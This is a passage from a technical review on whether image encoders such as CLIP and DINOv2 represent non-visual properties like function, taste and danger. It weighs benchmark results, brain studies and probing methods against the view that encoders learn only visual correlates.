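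Random guessing would therefore score one half. An encoder that relies only on appearance would score lower than that when the distractor looks more like the query than the related object does. A low score does not prove that the encoder lacks the information, because a strong similarity in shape can mask a weaker signal of relatedness that a linear probe might still find.

The same formula shows which of CLIP's leads are secure. The benchmark reports no confidence intervals, but treating the two models in each comparison as independent gives these approximate 95% ranges for POPORO:

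| CLIP's lead over the image-only model | Points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, all triplets | 22.5 | 15.8 to 29.2 |
| Base transformer, all triplets | 4.5 | −1.7 to 10.7 |
| Large transformer, all triplets | 10.0 | 4.5 to 15.5 |
| Large transformer, thematic triplets | 9.2 | 0.2 to 18.2 |

Both models saw the same triplets, so a paired test would probably give narrower ranges. With the current ranges, the lead on thematic triplets, which matters most for the second view, could be close to zero.

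### Other differences between the models

The models differ in more than captions, which is a bigger problem than sampling error. CLIP learned from about 300 times as many images as VICReg. The benchmark's makers argue that the amount of data cannot fully explain CLIP's lead, since the two ResNet-50 models classify ImageNet photographs almost equally well (73.3% and 73.2%). That argument is weak because VICReg trained on ImageNet itself, so an equal score there does not mean that it has seen as much of everything else. DINOv2's training set is much closer in size to CLIP's, and CLIP's lead over DINOv2 is smaller.

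Some of the CLIP models also seem to have learned from category labels. The benchmark lists an ImageNet accuracy of 85.93% for the base CLIP, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 79.5% for the original CLIP with a linear probe. The higher figure would be normal for a fine-tuned base model, since the model library MMClassification lists 81.77% for a fine-tuned CLIP that uses coarser image patches. The method description also mentions fine-tuned CLIP models from timm, a library of pretrained networks. timm's *Model card for vit_large_patch14_clip_224.openai_ft_in12k_in1k* describes a large CLIP with further training on two sets of ImageNet labels, and its size, 304.2 million parameters, matches that of the benchmark's large CLIP.

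If this is right, the large CLIP model was trained with both captions and labels, while DINOv2 was trained with neither. This probably does not affect the comparison between the CLIP ResNet-50 and VICReg, because the CLIP ResNet-50 has a much lower ImageNet accuracy and shows no sign of fine-tuning.

Labels matter especially on PoporoIN, because its photographs come from ImageNet. The base transformer trained on ImageNet labels, without captions, scored 74.2% there, higher than six of the seven CLIP models. On POPORO the same network trailed both CLIP and DINOv2, so its success on PoporoIN may depend on having learned to sort images into ImageNet's classes.

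Architecture and the choice of weights also have large effects. Replacing a label-trained ResNet-50 with a label-trained transformer raises the POPORO score by 15.5 points. *Can Deep Neural Networks Match the Related Objects?*, an earlier version of the benchmark paper, reports that a label-trained ResNet-50 got 58.5% of the same triplets right, compared with 48.25% in 2026. The newer network classifies ImageNet better, so the drop must come from how it was trained or from the layer that supplied the vectors. The drop is as large as the large CLIP's lead over DINOv2.

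PoporoIN also leaves out the pairs that would be most informative about non-visual concepts. During the review, its makers removed pairs related mainly by cultural convention, without a direct visual cue. A horseshoe and a four-leaf clover, linked only because people think both are lucky, would be such a pair. The remaining thematic pairs include the corkscrew and the wine bottle, and a natural photograph of a corkscrew may well have a bottle in it.

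The benchmark's figures show PoporoIN photographs with class names printed over them. The names were probably added only for display, since the method section describes the inputs simply as ImageNet validation images. If the names had been in the test images, CLIP would have had a large advantage because it can recognize printed text.

### Training on the same images

Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO models on the same 10 million images, which allows a fairer test. The two scored about the same on ImageNet, at 65.8% and 66.4%. CLIP was much better at telling car models apart (74.7% against 54.1%) and better with bird species (52.3% against 43.0%), but slightly worse with flowers (78.7% against 80.7%). Captions on the web often name the model of a car, so the encoder learns from them which small visible differences matter. This is a real benefit of language, but it helps the encoder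 separate things that look alike, which is nearly the opposite of grouping things that look different.

Liu and colleagues also connected each encoder to a language model and asked questions about pictures. The average score over 20 tests was 41.4% with CLIP and 40.7% with DINO. CLIP's clearest advantage, 7.5 points, was on questions that required reading text in the image. None of these tests measures whether the encoder relates a corkscrew to a wine glass. Running POPORO on this matched pair would separate the effect of captions from that of data far better than the comparison with VICReg does.

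With enough data, language-supervised models may lose even their advantage in reading text in images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes image-only models of one to seven billion parameters, trained on the same set of billions of web images as CLIP-style models. They matched language-supervised models at answering questions about pictures, including charts and printed text. But a language model produces the answers in such tests, so once the encoder has identified an object, the language model could supply what the object is used for.

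Models with equal accuracy can also organise their representations differently. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) compares training on captions with training on class labels, using the same architecture and computing budget for both. Captions did not improve accuracy at fine-grained classification, but the two kinds of model still differed when examined with methods that trace which parts of an image drive a prediction.

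Gjølbye and colleagues took another approach, adding captions to ten models that had already learned from images alone. They used photographs without detectable writing, then repeated their test with words printed on pictures. In DINOv3-H, the share of words with a synonym among their ten nearest neighbours rose from about 2% to 11%, or to 8% with spoken captions. The other nine models changed little, and DINOv3-H became worse at matching countries to their capitals. Captions seem to have strengthened some associations that this model already had while weakening others, though Gjølbye and colleagues could not rule out that it learned new ones.

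### Neurons that respond to unlike things

The idea that CLIP groups things by meaning dates to 2021, when OpenAI examined individual neurons in one of its CLIP models. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", which look nothing alike. Writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog could make the model classify the dog as a piggy bank.

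The second neuron is close to what the language view predicts, because money connects its two triggers. Other neurons had learned less welcome associations, such as one for the Middle East that also responded to terrorism. A photograph does not establish that link, but a model could easily learn it from news captions.

The evidence is limited because OpenAI identified the neurons by the inputs that activated them most, which favours striking examples, and did not search an image-only model for similar neurons. Written words also account for part of the effect, since a neuron that responds to "$$$" may encode the symbol's meaning, learned from captions, but little about the uses of objects.

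*Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (2025) compares a language-trained ResNet with a vision-only one by counting the neurons in each that respond selectively to faces, bodies, places or words. The language-trained network had more of these neurons, but each was less specific to its category, and the same held for CLIP. One would expect this broader tuning if language links categories to one another. But all four categories are visible, so the comparison does not test function or value.

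### Descriptions without visible features

More evidence comes from the text that CLIP matches most closely to an image. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with a sentence about each possible class, and one might expect more accurate sentences to describe what the class looks like. In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) trained a language model to write descriptions that CLIP matches as closely as possible to photographs of each class. They then sorted the descriptions into those that mention visible features, those that give only non-visual facts (such as that a bird is North American), and those that give no information (such as "click to enlarge").

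They tried seven models of the CLIP type on six collections of photographs. In 19 cases, informative descriptions improved accuracy on their own, and in 15 of those the non-visual ones either dominated or made a large contribution. These are the percentages of photographs that the original CLIP classified correctly:

| Descriptions used | Flowers | Pets | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 generic phrases | 63.3 | 84.7 | 51.5 | 59.6 |
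| With visible features | 66.9 | 86.2 | 53.4 | 55.8 |
| Only non-visual facts | 73.5 | 87.4 | 50.4 | 60.6 |
| No information | 72.2 | 87.5 | 46.5 | 60.7 |

For flowers, non-visual facts raised accuracy by ten points, much more than visible features did. But descriptions with no information did almost as well for flowers, and as well or slightly better for pets and dogs. Much of the gain must therefore come from something other than the facts, perhaps from wording that resembles the captions CLIP was trained on, so it doesn't show that CLIP's image vectors contain facts about where a flower grows. Non-visual facts clearly beat empty phrases only for birds, and there they did worse than the generic ones.

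The method also tests how well the outputs of a text encoder and an image encoder match. Adding a sentence about a flower's native region changes the text vector but not the photograph's. A better match could mean that the image encoder has learned about regions, or only that the new text vector happens to be closer to pictures of that flower.

### Evidence from the brain

If CLIP's advantage came only from more data, it should have no special connection with language in people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language modulates vision*, looked for such a connection in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, the region on the underside of the brain that recognises objects. They compared three encoders with the same ResNet-50 design: CLIP, MoCo (trained on images alone) and a ResNet-50 trained on category labels.

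They calculated how different each pair of objects was in a model's vectors and in people's brain activity, then correlated the two sets of differences after removing whatever the other models could explain. In all four brain-scan datasets, including one of deaf people who use sign language, CLIP explained some variation in brain activity that the label-trained ResNet-50 and MoCo did not. The effect was stronger in the left half of the brain, where most people process language. CLIP's vectors also best matched people's judgements of how similar or related objects are, followed by ResNet-50's and then MoCo's.

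The models share a design but still differ in their training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that trained a CLIP-style model and an image-only model on the same dataset and found that CLIP's advantage at predicting brain activity shrank. The remaining advantage was mostly in brain areas that respond to bodies and faces.

In their second experiment, they scanned 33 stroke patients and measured how intact the nerve fibres were between the left visual region and the left angular gyrus, an area involved in language. The more intact the connection, the better CLIP fitted the patient's visual activity (a correlation of 0.41) and the worse MoCo fitted it (−0.50). The matching connection on the right side showed no such relation. This result is harder to explain by a larger training set, which would not by itself make CLIP's fit depend on a link to a language area.

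Still, 33 patients is a small group, and damage to one connection may come with other changes in the brain. Patients saw grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each is normally red, so their brain activity may partly reflect recalling the usual colour. Since none of the pictures showed a tool, the experiment provides little evidence about function.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed the same natural images to humans and macaques. Human visual responses fitted CLIP better and also followed the affordances linked to tool use, whereas the macaques' responses fitted MoCo and low-level image statistics. The influence of language on human vision could explain this difference, but so could experience, since humans handle far more tools than macaques do. Chen, Liu and colleagues mention a further complication, a finding that models trained only on text predict activity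 in the macaque visual cortex about as well as vision models do. Macaques have no language, so the text models' success must come from regularities in the world that text and vision both reflect.

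## The view that such features are visual correlates

Supporters of both previous views treat a high probe score as a sign that an encoder has learned something about use, taste or danger. Critics reply that an encoder that represents only visible features could produce the same score. For example, lemons are sour and recognizable in photographs, so a probe that detects lemons will predict sourness even if nothing in the encoder's vector represents taste.

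The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let X be the image, c a kind of object and Y the property. If the image reveals nothing about the property beyond the object's kind, then

P(Y | X) = Σ_c P(Y | c) P(c | X).

The term P(c | X) is ordinary visual recognition. The term P(Y | c) is a fixed number for each kind, which the probe can learn from its labels. Suppose that 80% of weapons and 10% of tools in the training list are dangerous, and that a new object is 70% likely to be a weapon and 30% likely to be a tool, judging by its looks. Its predicted chance of being dangerous is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. The encoder supplies only the 70% and 30%, while the 80% and 10% come from whoever labelled the training list.

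Oneata and colleagues tested their probes on objects left out of training, so the probes could not have relied on a list of individual kinds. They could still have relied on broader groups, because a machete lands near the knives and swords even if the training list has no machetes. Much of the evidence for the other two views is open to the same reading:

| Observation | If encoders learn the concept | If encoders learn only correlates |
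|---|---|---|
| Probes predict danger for objects left out of training | Dangerous things share something in the representation | The new objects look like the weapons and predators in the training list |
| Vision and text models do well on the same properties | Both have learned the same facts | Some properties follow kinds that any model can separate |
| CLIP beats image-only models at matching related objects | Captions link things that people use together | Captions teach finer categories, and CLIP saw more images |
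| A probe predicts that tablecloths have four legs | The encoder links tablecloths with tables | The photographs contain tables |

DINOv3 groups the printed names of countries with those of their capitals. This fits the correlate view less well, because the word "Berlin" looks nothing like "Germany". But the finding concerns writing in pictures, not the uses of objects.

A critic can always suggest another visual correlate after the fact, so the view needs to predict errors in advance. Things that look right but lack the property should score high, and things that have the property but look unusual should score low.

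### Comparing a network with people

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler et al., 2025) looked for errors of this kind using a task in which people see three objects, such as a guitar, an elephant and a chair, and pick the odd one out. The study took 4.7 million existing human judgments about the 1,854 objects in THINGS and simulated 20 million more with VGG-16, an older network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

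VGG-16 cannot perform the task, so the researchers calculated its choices. They ran 24,102 photographs, 13 of each object, through the network and recorded its activations at the penultimate layer. For any three photographs, the pair whose activations had the largest dot product counted as the most similar, and the remaining photograph was the odd one out.

They then searched for a short list of dimensions that would reproduce the choices. Each object i gets a list of weights w(i), one for each dimension, and the probability of pairing i with j and leaving out k is

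P(i, j) = exp(w(i) · w(j)) / [exp(w(i) · w(j)) + exp(w(i) · w(k)) + exp(w(j) · w(k))].

No weight can be negative, so one dimension can't cancel out another. The fitting also pushes most weights to zero, so a few properties describe each object. The procedure started with 150 dimensions and kept 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16, which captured 83% and 84% of the variation in similarity, respectively.

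Two lab members classed each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear after looking at its top images, without knowing whether it came from people or from VGG-16. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, while VGG-16's were mostly visual (such as "round" or "green") or mixed. The same difference appeared in a separate check with text embeddings, so the raters' habits were not the only cause.

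This supports the correlate view, with two reservations. First, people could draw on everything they know about a guitar, while the calculation for VGG-16 used every part of the network's vector without reweighting. Second, the network's data included 13 photographs of each object, but the human data included only one. Differences between photographs of the same object, which are mostly visual, could therefore affect the network's dimensions but not the human ones.

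"Semantic" is also broader than "non-visual". The semantic dimensions included food, technology and the home, and people can recognise most food by sight. A network whose dimensions were all semantic in this sense might still have learned only visible categories.

### Testing what a dimension responds to

A dimension whose top images are all animals may respond to animals, fur or grass. To find out which, Mahner and colleagues needed scores for new images, so they fitted a linear regression that predicts an image's score on each dimension from VGG-16's activations. The regression explained more than 75% of the variation in every dimension, and more than 85% in most.

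They used the regression in three tests. First, they made heat maps showing which parts of a photograph most affected a given score, and these parts generally suited the dimension's label. Second, they produced 100,000 random images with the image generator StyleGAN-XL, kept those with the highest predicted scores on a dimension, and adjusted the generator's input step by step to raise the scores further. The resulting images also matched the labels people had given. Third, they altered the colour, shape or background of existing images, and the scores mostly rose or fell as expected.

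The last test is causal, because changing the image changed the score. But it covers only the path from the image to the dimension, so it does not show that VGG-16 uses the dimension to classify anything.

The researchers found problems when they compared the network's dimensions with the human ones. The best-matched pair had a correlation of 0.80, and the correlations declined steadily across the remaining pairs. Animals scored consistently high on the human dimension for animals, but on the closest VGG-16 dimension some animals scored very low, while cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. The network's string dimension also included things that are not like string, perhaps because they are thin and curved.

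Mahner says in the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way humans do?* that standard techniques would have missed these failures. Generated images show what scores highest on a dimension, but they cannot show which animals it leaves out.

The error with cages has at least two possible explanations, and under both the dimension does not stand for "animal". The dimension may respond to the distinctive texture of mesh, which would make it a plain visual correlate. But cages also appear in photographs with animals, so the model could have learned that the two occur together, as supporters of the images-alone view would expect.

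The mismatch also affects choices. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the predicted odd-one-out choice changed across 10 million triplets. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people's choices, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for those of VGG-16. In a sizable share of triplets, people and VGG-16 chose the same odd one out for different reasons, so agreement in behaviour is weak evidence of a shared concept.

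### Newer and more varied networks

Mahner and colleagues repeated the rating exercise on four other networks, including CLIP, because VGG-16 is more than ten years old and learned only from class labels. All four had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than people did. The visual bias was smaller in CLIP, which is consistent with the language view, but training on captions did not remove it.

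Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used the same human judgments in a stricter comparison. They gave an algorithm the distances between objects according to people and according to a model, but not the objects' names, so it had to match the objects from the pattern of distances alone. With the best CLIP models, it matched about 20% of objects correctly, out of more than a thousand candidates. With self-supervised models, it matched individual objects no better than chance, but it put them in the right broad category more often than chance.

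The image-only models in that study had therefore learned rough groupings such as animals and vehicles but not the finer relations that people see within them. This is what one would expect if the models relied mostly on appearance. The study used self-supervised methods that are older or weaker than DINOv2, but *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) similarly describes DINOv2 as strong on categories and weak on attributes that captions name. DINOv2 passed that paper's screening test on three of 15 attributes: whether something is alive, its real size, and whether one can move through it.

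The largest follow-up found stronger evidence that networks encode semantic content. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 models, including 51 transformers and a range of self-supervised and language-supervised networks. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, and crowd workers labelled a sample of 1,059 dimensions. The workers could identify no pattern in 78% of the dimensions that few models shared, compared with 4% of the most widely shared dimensions, 80% of which were semantic or mixed.

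The two studies count mixed dimensions differently, so this result does not necessarily reverse the one for VGG-16. The 2025 study groups mixed dimensions with the visual ones to show a visual bias, and the 2026 study groups them with the semantic ones to show that models converge on concepts. The widely shared dimensions contributed no more to a model's overall similarity structure than the others. A model may therefore share semantic dimensions with most other models even though much of its similarity structure depends on something else.

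Mahner, Lam and colleagues also measured how closely each dimension follows the kind of object shown. With 12 photographs of every object, they could split the variation in a dimension's scores into differences between kinds and differences among photographs of the same kind:

η² = (variation between kinds) / (total variation).

If a dimension gives every carrot the same high score and every spoon the same low one, η² is 1, meaning that all the variation lies between kinds of object. In the tenth of dimensions most widely shared among models, about 78% of the variation lay between kinds, compared with about 29% in the least shared tenth. So the dimensions that models have in common largely reflect what kind of thing an object is. This is the middle step in the argument from correlates.

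The researchers believe that categories don't fully explain the result, because models with more shared dimensions predicted human judgments better even after allowing for how closely each model follows categories. But their measure of this uses the 1,854 specific kinds, so broad visible groups such as food and animals could still account for the result. Agreement with people was also modest. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted the human choice of odd one out 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

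Low agreement can also mean that the information is present but has little weight. One of the methods in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* tests a model's choices after a learned linear transformation,

x′ = Wx + b,

where x is the model's vector for an image, and W and b come from fitting human judgments. The transformation receives nothing about a new image except x, so if it improves agreement on new objects, x must already have contained something relevant. That something could still be a visual correlate to which people happen to give more weight.

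### Backgrounds, cameras and compression

Some correlates are in the object's surroundings. Saucepans usually appear in kitchens, so a probe for "used for cooking" could succeed by detecting tiles and worktops. Cutting out the object or placing it on a white background, as POPORO does, removes this cue. Mahner, Lam and colleagues repeated their analysis on ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles, and found a similar ranking of models (a correlation of 0.81). The pattern of sharing between models therefore does not depend on the tidy photographs in THINGS, but the check did not test whether individual dimensions depend on backgrounds.

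Other traces are invisible to people. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 encoders record how a photograph was taken or processed. They applied one of six JPEG compression settings at random to each training image and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the encoder's vector. They did the same for three levels of sharpening, three sizes and four methods of resizing. Some language-supervised encoders exceeded 80% accuracy on compression, sharpening and size, where chance accuracy is 17%, 33% and 33%. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

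Cameras were harder to test because people use different equipment for different subjects. Bird photographers favour long lenses, so a classifier could guess the lens from the bird. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera data, put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set, and covered the central 95% of every image. That left too little for the encoders to recognise the subject. From the remaining border, every language-supervised encoder identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some did so more than 30% of the time. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was higher on uncovered images, which suggests that camera and subject are correlated in ordinary photographs.

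These traces also affect which images an encoder places close together. In one version of CLIP, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54% for DINOv2. To rule out differences in subject, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then used each picture as a query to find the other picture of the same subject. One encoder's success rate fell from almost 100% to below 85% when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the query.

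How much this matters depends on whether the trace correlates with the category. Ramos and colleagues classified photographs by their nearest neighbours in a training set. When they assigned compression settings at random, accuracy was only slightly below normal. When images of the wrong classes shared the test image's setting and images of the right class did not, accuracy fell sharply for some encoders, especially language-supervised ones.

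The likely reason is that self-supervised training distorts the colours and sharpness of images, which teaches the network to ignore these properties. When the researchers trained a CLIP-style model with similar distortions, the traces became much weaker. This explanation is incomplete, because SigLIP is trained without heavy distortions but still retains less information about compression than other language-supervised encoders.

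The risk is probably small for function and danger, because Oneata and colleagues averaged many photographs of each object, which would tend to cancel out accidental traces. Averaging does not help if most photographs of an object share a trace. For example, photographs of luxury watches may be mainly professional product shots, and those of alarm clocks may be taken mainly with phones. A probe for price could then be partly detecting the type of camera, and CLIP's greater sensitivity to such traces would make it appear to encode price better than DINOv2 does.

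### If the correlate is reliable

Defenders of the encoders can argue that little is lost by calling a reliable correlate the concept, since people also judge by appearance. Someone who sees a lemon expects it to be sour without tasting it, and nobody can tell two objects apart from identical photographs. If a visible feature predicts danger 95% of the time, a person sorting holiday photos has little reason to care whether the encoder represents danger itself or only the visible feature.

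But the 95% applies to a particular collection of images. Suppose that professionals photographed 90% of the expensive watches in a training set and 10% of the cheap ones. If the set has equal numbers of each, a probe that detects only professional photography is right 90% of the time. If the same watches are then listed at the same prices on a second-hand website where every seller uses a phone, the probe classifies them all as cheap and its accuracy falls to 50%.

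VGG-16's animal dimension would fail in a similar way even with the same camera. A search using it would return empty cages and miss some of the animals, even though the highest-scoring images looked entirely convincing.

A visual correlate is also unreliable for unfamiliar objects. Someone who understands cutting expects a shard of window glass to cut, even though it doesn't look much like a knife. An encoder that has learned only what knives look like gives the shard a low score for cutting. An encoder that responds to thin, straight edges gives the shard a higher score, but it may also give a high score to a plastic ruler.

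## Whether probe results survive controls for category and frequency

A probe's success on new objects shows that the encoder's vectors contain information that correlates with the property, but that information may only describe the objects' appearance. Part of the score may also come from the probe's own capacity to learn or from how common the property is.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe can seem to detect a concept that is absent from a representation if the concept is correlated with the model's main task. When tested on such a representation, the probe was right about half the time, as expected from guessing, if the concept and the task were unrelated, and more often if they were correlated.

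### A probe that detects only food

In the labels that Oneata and colleagues used, "tastes good" is true of 335 of the 1,854 concepts. Suppose that 380 concepts are food and that 320 of those are marked tasty (both figures are invented). A probe that answers "yes" to all food and "no" to everything else would do as follows:

| | Marked tasty | Not marked tasty |
|---|---|---|
| Food (probe answers "yes") | 320 | 60 |
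| Not food (probe answers "no") | 15 | 1,459 |

Its precision is 320/380 and its recall is 320/335, which gives

F1 = 2 × 320 / (380 + 335) = 640/715 ≈ 0.90.

Guessing "yes" at random for 18% of concepts gives an F1 of 0.18. This probe's F1 is 0.71 higher, and that difference exceeds the average score of every model in the study, even though the probe cannot distinguish a cake from a bag of flour.

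The example also shows that subtracting the score for guessing does not fully correct for frequency. A probe that answers "yes" to all 1,854 concepts has an F1 of 0.31, so it still scores 0.13 after the subtraction without using the image. Logistic regression would rarely answer "yes" for every concept when a property is uncommon, but scores for common and rare properties are still hard to compare.

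### Untrained encoders and random labels

The first control is an untrained copy of the encoder, since even random weights preserve some similarity between images. SigLIP's score more than tripled with training, so most of the score depends on what the encoder learned. But training also makes food easier to recognise, so the food detector passes this control too.

The second control tests how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model. They then gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random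 ones.

| Probe and representation | Real tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 |

The small neural network was slightly more accurate than the linear probe, but it also got 92.8% of the random tags right, so its accuracy is little evidence of what ELMo encodes. Probes on the untrained network came within a percentage point of the accuracy of those on the trained layers, and only selectivity clearly separated them. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

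*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random tags measures only the probe's own ability to learn, because a representation may itself make random tags easier to learn, for example by making each word easy to identify. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but other tests in the study suggested the opposite.

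A more basic limitation for object properties is that this control works only if the same words, or the same kinds of object, appear in both training and testing. Oneata and colleagues tested their probes on new concepts, and a random label for "sword" does not help a probe predict the random label for "machete". The control score would therefore fall to chance whatever the probe had learned. Their F1 selectivity does not use a control task.

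The random-label control makes sense when different photographs of the same object appear in training and testing. However, a food detector would also pass it, because it cannot memorise random labels for individual foods. High selectivity therefore rules out memorisation but not a correlated category. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far in treating it as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shuffled the labels for a probe on the image representations of LLaVA-NEXT, a vision-language model, and the probe then sorted images into coarse classes with only 10% accuracy. This suggests that the probe wasn't simply memorising, but it doesn't rule out a correlated category.

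### Testing within a category

To catch the food detector, a researcher can test it on the 380 foods alone. It answers "yes" to all of them, and its F1 actually rises slightly:

F1 = 2 × 320 / (380 + 320) ≈ 0.91.

F1 hides the failure because most of the foods are tasty. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on tasty and other foods, reveals it:

½ × (320/320 + 0/60) = 0.5.

This is the score for guessing. Another suitable measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the probe scores a random tasty food above a random food that isn't tasty. The food detector gets 0.5 on this measure too, since it gives every food the same score. With 60 foods in the smaller group, chance could move balanced accuracy by about 0.07, so a probe would need at least 0.57 to count as better than guessing.

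The researcher should also train the probe on foods alone. If the training set includes hammers and giraffes, the probe may learn to detect food because that is the easiest way to separate the labels, even if the vectors also contain information about taste. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that identity is easier to probe for than colour. With 16 training examples per concept, a linear probe chose the right object name out of four 87% of the time, but the right colour only 55% of the time. The full vision-language model chose the right colour 90% of the time, so the colour information was available.

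Passing the test among foods still doesn't prove that the encoder represents taste. Desserts look different from raw ingredients, so a dessert detector would also beat 0.5. One could then test among desserts alone, but this cannot go on forever. If C is the exact kind of object and every kind has a single label, C settles the property Y completely, and the encoder's vector Z can add nothing:

I(Z; Y | C) = 0.

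No encoder could pass a test that controlled for category this finely. Researchers therefore have to say how broad their categories are, and a result holds only for categories of that breadth.

### Removing what the category predicts

Testing within categories leaves few examples in each. Researchers can instead keep all the concepts and shuffle the labels within each category, so that 320 foods are still marked tasty but are chosen at random. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can learn only how common tastiness is in each category. If a probe trained on the real labels does no better on new concepts, its score comes from category.

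*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control on language models. Its probes predict from a model's internal state whether an intervention using that state will succeed. Success was more common early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control probes therefore used labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat them in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. The same procedure would work for images if labels were shuffled within each supercategory instead.

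*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a more general method, which can also handle low-level image features. The researcher trains one probe on a list of baseline features B and another on B together with the encoder's vector Z, then takes

gain = score(B, Z) − score(B).

For taste, B could contain the supercategory, the average colour and brightness, and the proportion of the picture that the object fills. Conditioning on B is better than subtracting the baseline's score from the encoder's, score(Z) − score(B). Suppose an encoder could pick out the few unpleasant foods but was worse than B at recognising food. The subtraction might give a negative result, whereas the conditional method would still count what the encoder adds.

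The difference changed a conclusion about the language model RoBERTa, where information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditioning on the input layer's word vectors showed that only the part already available in those vectors had faded. The paper demonstrates the method only on text.

A simpler version subtracts each category's average vector from the vectors of its members, z′ = z − z̄(c), and trains the probe on what is left. This removes the average difference between foods and tools, but leaves differences between subcategories. It can also remove information about the concept being tested. If foods are tastier than tools, vectors that encoded taste would lose that difference too.

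### Holding out whole categories

Researchers could train a probe for danger on images of weapons and tools, then test it on images of animals and chemicals. If the probe succeeded, it probably would not have just memorized which categories are dangerous, because the test categories would be new. Failure would be less informative, because an encoder might represent dangerous animals and dangerous tools differently.

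In their study of typical colour, Chen and colleagues held out all photographs of each test object from training, but they did not hold out broader groups such as fruit, so a probe tested on lemons could have learned from other yellow fruit. They also included 50 Pokémon, favouring grey, brown and red ones to balance the colours. A probe that recognised the drawing style could have used it to narrow down the typical colour, though the effect must be small because Pokémon make up only 7% of the concepts.

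This test suits danger or price better than taste. In the invented split, only 15 tasty things are not food, so a probe trained without food would have almost no tasty examples to learn from.

### Dangerous and harmless things

Sommerauer and Fokkens used controls close to these, but on word vectors. They started from norms in which 30 volunteers described each of 638 concepts. Volunteers had described a falcon as a bird but not as an animal, so a missing property could not count as a "no". The researchers first filled the gaps by inferring, for example, that food almost certainly has no wheels.

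The things without wheels were then mostly food, animals and plants, so a classifier could succeed by recognising vehicles. The researchers therefore asked crowd workers about additional words, including words whose vectors were close to those of things with the property. For "has wheels", they searched near "car", "sledge" and "ship". They kept only clear cases and checked disagreements by hand.

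The choice of negative examples can greatly affect the scores. The researchers had predicted that classifiers would fail on "made of wood", since text rarely mentions it, but the classifiers scored about 0.85. They attribute this to the many animals and foods among the negative examples. The result for danger was more robust. The classifiers scored 0.86 on the more varied set that crowd workers supplied (131 dangerous and 84 harmless things) and only slightly higher, 0.88, on the full set (177 and 104).

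However, most items in the varied set are dangerous, so answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 0.76, and the classifiers scored only 0.10 higher. Their individual answers are more persuasive, because they separated the rhinoceros from the zebra within one category. One classifier also labelled an imitation pistol as harmless. In text, the word "imitation" indicates that the pistol is harmless, but in a photograph it might look just like a real one.

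The researchers tested one word at a time and trained on all the rest, so the training set still included other dangerous animals when they tested "rhinoceros". They planned to separate the categories in later work. Another of their tests suggests that the classifiers relied on categories. After training on words that mean only an animal or only a food, the classifiers should have marked words such as "chicken" as both, but they correctly identified only each word's dominant meaning.

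An image version would need several visible categories, such as animals, plants, tools and household liquids, each with dangerous and harmless members. People would have to check every label. The photographs would need similar backgrounds, or a probe might detect zoo fences instead of danger. They would also need to be free of writing, because bottles of bleach carry printed warnings. Each category in turn would have to be left out of training and used to test the probe.

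No one appears to have tested whether probe results on images survive controls for category and frequency. Oneata and colleagues trained probes for "is dangerous" but did not control for category. The study of typical colour comes closest to such a test.

### When nonsense scores well

Even a well-controlled probe can mislead if its scoring method measures the wrong thing. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) took word vectors from the input layer of the language model BERT and trained models to predict three sets of norms from them. The McRae norms list 2,526 features for 541 concepts, and the Buchanan norms list 3,981 for 4,436. Both are sparse, meaning almost every entry is zero. The Binder ratings are dense, with each of 534 concepts rated on all 62 aspects of experience.

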